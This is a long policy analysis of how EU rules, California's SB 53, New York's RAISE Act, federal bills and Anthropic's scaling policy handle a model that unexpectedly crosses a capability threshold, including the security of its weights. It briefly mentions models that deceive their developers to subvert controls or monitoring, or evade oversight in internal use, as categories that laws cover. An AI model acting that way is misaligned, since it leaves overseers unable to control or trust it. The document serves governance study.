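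It is less clear that the Commission can check the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the Union to be able to verify compute figures and evaluation results. Compute is easier to verify because it can be checked against chips, contracts and electricity bills, whereas a low test score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full capabilities.

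### Older models and the 2026 amendment

Companies that put a model on the Union market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DLA Piper notes that a model nearly ready on 2 August 2025 but not yet available gets no extension. The Commission expected companies that were training or planning a systemic-risk model at that point to notify it within two weeks, by 16 August 2025.

The extension covers an older model throughout its life, which under the guidelines includes any later training by the provider. A model released in June 2025 therefore appears to keep the August 2027 deadline even if post-training in 2026 carries it over a capability threshold. This is generous, given that such training is the kind of change that makes old forecasts unreliable.

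The Union amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. It postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses of AI in sensitive settings. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks no changes to Articles 51 and 52, so the two-week notice period and the 10^25 threshold remain unchanged. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the amendment also gave the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That could help when a product provides the evidence that its model has crossed the threshold, because the same office supervises both.

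### The example model

The developer may owe a notice by 15 May, depending on how one reads Article 52. This assumes that the Commission's powers are in force, that the developer offered the distilled version in the Union on 15 April, and that the full model matches the most advanced models in at least some dangerous respect.

| Reading of Article 52 | When the clock starts | Notice due |
|---|---|---|
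| Only compute triggers notice (the Commission's guidelines) | Never, at 8×10^24 operations | None |
| Capability triggers notice as soon as the model has it | 1 March at the latest | 15 March at the latest |
| Capability triggers notice once the developer discovers it | 1 May | 15 May |

On the Commission's reading, no notice is due on 15 May. Notice would be due that day only if a court both rejected the guidelines and read a condition of knowledge into the article. A cautious developer might notify by then anyway, since doing so would carry little risk and the AI Office encourages informal contact during training.

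Further training could still trigger the two-week deadline. The developer has 2×10^24 operations left before the presumption applies. If it decided on 10 May to spend another 2.5×10^24 on post-training, the total would come to 1.05×10^25 and a notice would be due by 24 May. Even then, the notice should include, in particular, the compute figure and the method of estimating it. The guidelines don't list the 1 May test result among the required contents.

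The heavier duties follow a different timetable. If the model met the capability condition on 1 March, the developer had to secure it adequately from that day at the latest, and ordinary protection at three sites may have been inadequate for two months. If threatened with a fine, the developer could defend itself by showing that it had forecast carefully, but that defence would weaken quickly from 1 May. If the Commission instead designated the model on 1 July, the duties would begin when it informed the developer, and the developer could not ask for a reassessment until 1 January.

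The April release may have brought the full model within the Act. The guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the Commission could argue that the developer put the full model on the market when it released the distilled version.

### Is 10^25 still the right figure?

Critics usually object that the threshold now catches too many models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the threshold reflected 2023 technology and that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

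The Commission says in the FAQ that it must adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, but it does not say when that will be. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission defends the lower figure of 10^23 operations that it uses to identify general-purpose models. It concedes there that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but considers it the most suitable measure for now, partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

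Raising the threshold would let a small evaluation unit concentrate on fewer models, but it would make the problem of unexpected crossings worse. If the presumption began at 10^26, the example model would be at 8% of the threshold instead of 80%, and its developer could do much more training before having to notify the Commission. Article 51 allows the Commission to raise the figure and add capability benchmarks in the same delegated act. A benchmark score would be a suitable trigger for the two-week notice period when a crossing is unexpected. The Commission would still have to specify who runs the test, how thorough the elicitation must be and which event starts the two weeks.

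## State laws and federal bills in the United States

A developer in the United States that discovers its model has unexpectedly crossed a capability threshold does not have to report this under California's or New York's frontier AI law, as long as no incident has followed. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework. Both also require incident reports, but nearly all the incidents they cover involve actual harm. Several proposals in Congress would let the government test or block a finished model, but none was law in early December 2026.

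### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Under the text the California Legislature passed, this count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year are classed as "large" and have more duties.

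SB 53's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and California has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a smaller model based on its capabilities. A model trained with 9×10^25 operations is outside SB 53 even if its developer's tests show it can help a novice make a biological weapon.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that the compute threshold has no strong technical basis. When the Biden administration first used it in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Because compute is also only a rough guide to capability, Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal centre write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. California's Department of Technology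 must review developments every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

### What the framework must contain

A large developer's framework must address "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes an exception for information already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

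The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. It must also describe how the developer uses cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Finally, it must explain how the developer reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that a model in internal use will get around human oversight.

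SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which makes their voluntary promises legally binding. The law itself sets no thresholds and no minimum level of security. If a developer's framework requires stronger security for any model above the biology threshold, keeping such a model under ordinary security breaks California law, even if the developer never releases it. The state has much less to enforce if the framework promises only "appropriate" security.

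The developer can also change its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but does not forbid weakening a commitment. A developer surprised by a test result could therefore raise the threshold and explain why. The explanation would be public and probably embarrassing, which would discourage such changes somewhat.

Only large developers face fines under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation depending on its severity, and only the state attorney general can bring a case. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.01% of that revenue, compared with a European maximum of 3%.

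### Why a crossing alone is not reportable

Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
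- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A test result showing that a model is more capable than forecast is none of these four reportable incidents. The first three require harm, as the summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) makes clear. The fourth doesn't, but it concerns how a model behaves towards its developer, so it doesn't cover a model that answers every question honestly, including questions about making a pathogen. Even the theft of the weights is reportable only if someone is injured as a result. Under the European code of practice, by contrast, a signatory must report such a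 theft within five days, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

Requiring actual harm is reasonable in some respects, because harm is easier to establish than capability. A small state office receives few false alarms and does not have to argue with companies about test methods. But when the danger is a biological weapon, a report that arrives after the harm is of little use in preventing it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also notes that the state definitions depend on actual harm. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi (2026) presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and the government can check their claims. Ziosi adds that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

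The authorities may also learn by other routes that a model has crossed a threshold, though more slowly. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries go through a confidential channel, according to the Counsel Stack copy of the statute, so a developer can describe a dangerous capability without making it public. If the developer tests a model just after sending one summary, the next may be almost three months away.

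A large developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and their results. According to a legislative analysis of the bill, this includes whether the model reached any of the stated risk thresholds. But "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a developer that responds to a bad result by holding the model back, which is the safer choice, does not have to publish anything about it. If its staff don't use the model either, the developer may have nothing to put in the quarterly summary.

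SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company wrote in March, based on a careful forecast, that its new model could not help with biological weapons, and a later test showed that it could. The exception would protect the March statement, but it would not protect the company if it repeated the claim in May, knowing the test result. The company could avoid violating this prohibition by saying nothing about the risk.

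SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can do this even if the company doesn't report the danger itself. A model that unexpectedly crosses a capability threshold while its weights are poorly secured could well pose such a danger.

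### New York's RAISE Act as amended

The New York legislature originally passed a stricter law. The 2025 version prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have automatically held back such a model. It also required developers to report a theft of model weights if the theft was demonstrable evidence of increased risk, even if no one had been hurt. The governor signed a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The replacement drops the ban on release and follows California's definition of an incident.

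Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also redefined large developers by revenue instead of compute. Maldonado adds that the amendment removed a $100 million floor on training cost and the original coverage of distilled models. The text published by the New York State Senate still contains a declaration that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. This statement of legislative intent does not restore the ban on release.

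New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California, 72 hours rather than 15 days, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can make rules. This rulemaking power may be the most important difference between the two laws, because the office might use it to seek information about crossings without a new statute. A developer would probably object that the legislature had limited reporting to incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act has no third-party audits or whistleblower protections, and that large developers will pay assessments to fund the oversight.

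| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Framework covers thresholds and unreleased weights | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
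| Risk from internal use | Regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Regular summaries to the new office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Must report a crossing without an incident | No | No |

Illinois has since enacted a frontier law of its own, SB 315, with the same compute threshold.

### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ on whether a developer needs permission to release a finished model, and on who tests it.

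Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in what a release carried by Targeted News Service calls a major AI safety package. Independent organisations would evaluate an advanced model, and the developer could not release it until the government had approved it. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime. The advantage is that a model that proved more capable than expected would stay off the market during any delay. An official unsure about a surprising test result would not have to prove anything, because the developer would have to make its case before release. The drawback is that a slow official or a false alarm could hold up a release needlessly.

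The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original in July 2026, and Trahan later revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the July version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later substantial modification. Every developer of such a model would have had to publish a report on each new one and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, large developers would also have had to show that they followed a safety framework of their choosing. Only the very largest would have needed a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safety practices were adequate.

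The July bill also gave the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day. That wording does not clearly cover a finished model in storage, which the developer is neither developing nor deploying. The Secretary could stop a planned release, but it is less clear whether the Secretary could order the company to move the weights somewhere safer. The revised bill keeps a power to block dangerous models and relies on independent evaluators. It contains no binding federal safety standards, so an evaluator who found weak security could not hold the developer to a federal minimum.

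The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. This would catch some threshold crossings much earlier than a rule tied to release, because developers often use a model themselves for weeks or months before they sell it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

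The SAFE draft would also allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to make companies specify and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. A developer can plan to stay within a limit on inputs, such as compute, but it can't be sure of staying within a capability limit, because a model that turned out far better than forecast could put it in breach before anyone had run a test. A capability limit would therefore need either a margin for error or a rule about what the developer must do once it discovers that a model has exceeded the limit.

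In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Under the draft, the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, most of its duties would begin on 1 September 2028. Until then, the government could halt a dangerous model but would have no evaluators inside the companies to alert it to one. Hashim and colleagues, who consider SAFE the strongest of the three, call this delay its biggest problem.

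Another group of senators was negotiating a bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. This version would override state AI laws. The senators had not published any text.

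### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power to stop a model. On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that the company had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

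SB 53 also uses these figures, but to define the risks that a company has to plan for. In Anthropic's draft, they set the minimum danger that allows the government to act. The draft also requires the danger to be imminent, which could be hard to show when a model proves more capable than expected. If the developer discovers the capability before release and withholds the model, it can argue that no danger is imminent. The government would then have to show that theft or misuse was close, perhaps because the weights were poorly protected.

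Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided that the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. If a worrying result appeared in the first week of a six-week assessment, the deadline would therefore fall more than five weeks later. An evaluator could report sooner, but a better rule would count the 72 hours from the finding.

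The strongest criticism appears in the newsletter Transformer, where Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, with no standards or licences. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects this to make auditors compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. According to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

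Hashim also argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The draft would override frontier AI laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so tightening the rules would require another act of Congress. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the July FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

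Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" the company had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it (see also Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other objections.

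A better argument for the court requirement than those in Anthropic's public statements is that officials could use a power to block models to punish a company they dislike. In June, the government had used export law against two of Anthropic's models. Hashim accepts that the executive branch had targeted the company and reads the draft as an attempt at self-protection. But the law can protect a developer from abuse without requiring the government to win a case before it acts. Under the Senate negotiators' approach, the court reviews the order after it is issued, and the model stays blocked while the judge decides. This seems preferable, as long as the review is quick, because wrongly blocking a model costs a company some weeks of sales, while wrongly allowing one could lead to deaths.

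### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made four commitments to the White House in a voluntary accord signed on 29 September 2026, which set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

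The companies agreed on these dates with an administration task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. There is a deadline for hiring auditors but none for finishing an audit, so a signatory could meet every deadline and still have no outside check on a model it trained in December. An auditor already on contract could be useful after a surprising test result, since the company would not have to spend weeks finding one, but none of the published deadlines covers telling the government about such a result.

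### The example model

The example model, at 8×10^24 operations, is far below the state threshold. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act applies to it, even if its developer is a large company that also trains bigger models, because the duties apply to frontier models. Further training would not realistically change this, since reaching the threshold would take another 9.2×10^25 operations, more than eleven times the original run. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller foundation models, and the tests of 1 May are not an incident. The July version of the FRONTIER Act used the same compute threshold and would also have excluded the model.

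Suppose instead that training had taken 1.2×10^26 operations, both state laws were in force and the developer had revenues of $2 billion. Suppose also that the developer had promised in its framework to strengthen security for any model found to exceed the biology threshold, and that its regular summaries to the states were due on 31 March and 30 June.

| Event | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
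| Tests on 1 May show the crossing, with no incident | No incident report | No incident report |
| The developer leaves the weights under ordinary security | Breach of its framework; fine of up to $1 million | Breach of its framework; fine of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| The developer has assessed the risk of staff using the full model | Summary due by 30 June | Summary due by 30 June |
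| The developer learns on 1 May that someone stole the weights, with no injury | No incident report | No incident report |
| The developer learns on 1 May that the theft led to an injury | Report due by 16 May | Report due by 4 May |

The most useful duty on 1 May would therefore come from the developer's own framework. If the developer had made no specific commitments there, it could leave all three copies where they were. The distilled version released on 15 April would need a transparency report only if it counted as a frontier model itself.

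The federal proposals would change more if they covered the model and had taken full effect. Under MONITOR, the developer could not have released the full model without approval, and the distilled version would have needed its own approval in April if it was advanced enough for the bill to cover. Under SAFE, government evaluators would have tested the full model before staff began to use it. If staff had wanted to use it in early March, that test might have revealed the crossing two months sooner, before the distilled release. If the developer had kept the model in storage until May, a test tied to deployment would have come no earlier than the developer's own.

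Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would receive the 1 May result only through an evaluator. If an assessment finished on 20 May and showed an imminent risk, the evaluator would have to report by 23 May. The department would then have to persuade a court that an unreleased model was about to cause a disaster. Its best evidence would probably be that security at the three storage sites was only ordinary, and the developer could weaken that case by improving security before the hearing.

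## Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and stronger security for weights that already exist

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger security than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not determined that the model needed it. The company had prepared the protections in advance, so they were ready when its tests were inconclusive. A developer that discovers its model has unexpectedly crossed a capability threshold has to upgrade the security of weights it is already storing, and it can't recover a copy that someone has already taken.

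### Why Anthropic acted before it was sure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy then grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, whose security measures aimed to stop opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It included a deployment standard, which relied mainly on filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and a security standard to protect the weights from theft.

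Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's previous leading model, had stayed far enough below this threshold, but it did somewhat better than its predecessors on tasks related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started on the protections early because it wanted them in place before it might need them and expected to have to correct them after trying them out. Opus 4 then clearly outperformed 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

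Version 2.2 of the policy also required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. The company had to map the likely routes to misuse, run tests, elicit the model's abilities without safety training interfering, and forecast how much capability further training might add. If it could not make that case, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. It could later reverse the decision, and it said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

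### What the security standard covers

Anthropic added more than 100 controls to meet the standard. Under one of them, any employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization, and the permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

Another control limits how fast data can leave the computing systems that hold the weights. The weights are a very large file, so a slow connection gives the security team more time to notice a theft in progress. Anthropic described its first limits as preliminary and expected to tighten them until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult. Staff computers run only approved software, and outside companies that host Anthropic's models must apply equivalent protections. About 5.2% of employees worked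 on security, near the low end of the 5 to 10% the company had expected the standard to require.

The standard covers criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most employees, and government programmes that attack many targets at once. It excludes government programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten other groups with comparable resources. On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it activated the standard, Anthropic also excluded all "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

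Anthropic excludes the strongest outside attackers because it expects the model to add little to the harm they can already do. This is plausible for a government with its own weapons scientists, though that government might fail to keep the stolen weights secure. The same reasoning would not justify excluding employees with access, since a disgruntled engineer has no weapons programme but could sell or publish the weights.

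### RAND's five levels and where developers stand

Companies and governments often describe security for model weights using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). Each level of the scale includes the measures from the levels below it. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the report.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of added measures |
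|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Approval by several people; software that makes the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; limits on outbound data built into hardware |
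| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in commercial use |

ASL-3 is closest to RAND's SL3, but reducing insider risk is a main goal of SL3, which has no exception for employees who can access the weights. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements, appeared in 2026.

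Companies rarely say which level they have reached, so outsiders usually have to estimate it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written in 2026, puts the frontier companies broadly at SL3. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker thought that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. On either estimate, a government that made stealing model weights a priority would probably succeed.

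Outside partners can also weaken a company's security. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access Anthropic had given a contractor. Using a model is not the same as taking its weights, but Anthropic had been operating under ASL-3 for almost a year when this happened.

### What a developer can do after the discovery

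If the developer of the example model starts to upgrade its security on 1 May, it first has to find every copy. It knows about three storage sites, but there may also be checkpoints, automatic backups, fine-tuned versions on researchers' servers, and copies on machines belonging to cloud providers or customers. A thief needs only one copy, whatever its legal status. RAND warns that good security elsewhere does not help if a less secure copy exists, and it treats gathering the copies in a few monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other protections. The search could be quick if the developer has kept a register of copies. Otherwise, the developer has to look for large files and reconstruct who moved what, and it may never be certain that it has found everything.

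The developer can restrict access before it finishes the search. On the first day it can cancel standing permissions, require a second person's approval and block large outbound transfers. These steps will interrupt some research, but they are only a few of the controls in a full security standard.

Next, the developer should save the access and network logs from each site, which may hold the only evidence of an earlier theft, and then move or delete the copies it has found. Moving weights creates another copy, so the developer has to encrypt the transfer, check the new copy and then erase the original. The developer loses little by deleting spare copies, but deleting the last one throws away the whole training run. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

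The developer may have no power to delete copies on a partner's servers, and without a contract that requires safety measures, it can only ask the partner to adopt them. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised that its contracts would hold distribution partners to the same or similar safety measures.

### What the old logs can show

Frontier models can take up terabytes of storage. Suppose the example model's weights fill two terabytes, which is 1.6×10^13 bits.

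| Outbound speed | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days |

Without a limit on outbound traffic, a thief could have taken the weights overnight. A limit of 10 megabits per second would have given the security team more than two weeks to notice, if someone was watching. Under the same limit, a thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would have needed less than five days.

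A fast theft should leave an obvious spike in the traffic records, if the developer kept them. If it keeps records for only 30 days, a search on 1 May can go back only to 1 April and will miss all of March. A slow theft is harder to tell apart from ordinary traffic, and an expert intruder may have altered the logs. RAND notes that most operations by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

Nobody knows the real chance of theft, but an assumed figure shows how exposure adds up. Take a daily risk of 0.01%, which is about 3.6% a year. From 1 March to 1 May the weights spend 61 days under ordinary security, so the chance that someone steals them is

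1 − (1 − 0.0001)^61 ≈ 0.6%.

If each of the three sites carries that daily risk independently, the figure is about 1.8%. Better security from 1 May reduces the risk of a later theft, but not the chance that one had already happened. If a search of the logs would find 80% of thefts and turns up nothing, the developer's estimate should fall from 0.6% to about 0.12%.

The developer then has to decide whether to presume theft. On these figures, presuming theft after every late upgrade would be wrong more than 99% of the time, and if the law required it, the authorities would soon stop taking such reports seriously. But if the law never presumed theft, a developer would benefit from having kept poor records. A reasonable compromise would put the burden on the developer. If it has complete logs that show no suspicious transfer, it could carry on while continuing to monitor. If it can't account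 for a site or a period, it would have to warn the authorities confidentially and plan as though someone else might have the model. Public health and security agencies could then look for signs of misuse without the developer having to announce a theft that probably never happened.

Securing the weights also does not secure the knowledge of how to build a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes techniques and design know-how spread across code, documents and people's memories, which someone can sometimes pass on in a brief conversation. A rival who learned them would still need the data and computing power to train its own model, so a leak of this knowledge is less urgent than stolen weights.

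### How Anthropic's fallback rules changed

In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic planned to have stronger security in place before training a model that needed it. The company knew it might overshoot, so it built in a margin measured in "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as well as the number of operations. Its tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still a factor of 6 below the level of concern, and it would repeat them after every fourfold increase in effective compute. At worst, a model would pass the warning level just after one test, and the next test would catch it with a factor of 1.5 to spare.

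In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to provide the margin of a factor of 6, and that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques. Some of its tests had also left out basic elicitation methods.

The 2023 policy also set out what Anthropic would do if the margin failed. If a model had already passed the next level during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights. Senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of information security, would then meet to decide whether the danger justified deleting the weights. If the company found that it had underestimated a model already on sale, it would stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause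 in training or a long delay before release.

By May 2025 the deletion rule was firmer. Under version 2.2 of the policy, if Anthropic could not meet the required security standard at once, it could use simpler measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on a purpose-built isolated network. If no such measure was adequate, it would delete the weights. It also promised not to train models of equal or greater ability until it had met the standard. The company expected to delete weights only rarely, because some simpler protection would usually be available. That seems right for a model in storage, and even an unused deletion rule would have given the company a strong reason to prepare an isolated network. The company committed to act "promptly" but did not specify a number of days.

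Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no rule on deleting weights. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help produce known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. For models that could help experts create far more destructive new weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt roughly SL4 security, but promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3.

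Version 3.0 also narrows the promise to delay. The promise now covers only models that could dramatically accelerate research, and only in certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead or when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

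In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, because its tests sometimes could not show whether a model had crossed them. The company had introduced ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but thought that protections for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. The policy adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

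This is a serious argument against a lone company promising to stop training, but a weaker reason to drop the rules for weights that already exist. Isolating a finished model or deleting its spare copies burdens a company far less than a pause and gives competitors little advantage. Anthropic also objects that fixed lists of controls are too rigid and prefers to make an overall argument that the risk is low. A regulator would find it much easier to check whether a company had isolated its weights than to judge such an argument.

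Other companies' policies would not fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against standards drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, before the rewrite. Many companies promised to develop protections later without specifying them, or wrote that they "may consider" pausing. The study recommends safety margins and protections specified in advance, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

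### Three ways to write the duty

A law could give the developer a grace period after the discovery, require interim measures immediately, or require security in advance that would be adequate for the worst plausible result. The European Union's duty of adequate protection does not set out any of these timetables. The table compares them for the example model, again assuming a daily risk of 0.01% under ordinary security. The other assumptions are that stronger protection cuts this risk by 90%, the grace period lasts 30 days, and interim measures take two days to set up.

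| Legal design | Theft risk, 1 March to 1 May | Theft risk, 1 May to 31 May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day grace period | 0.61% | 0.30% | 0.91% |
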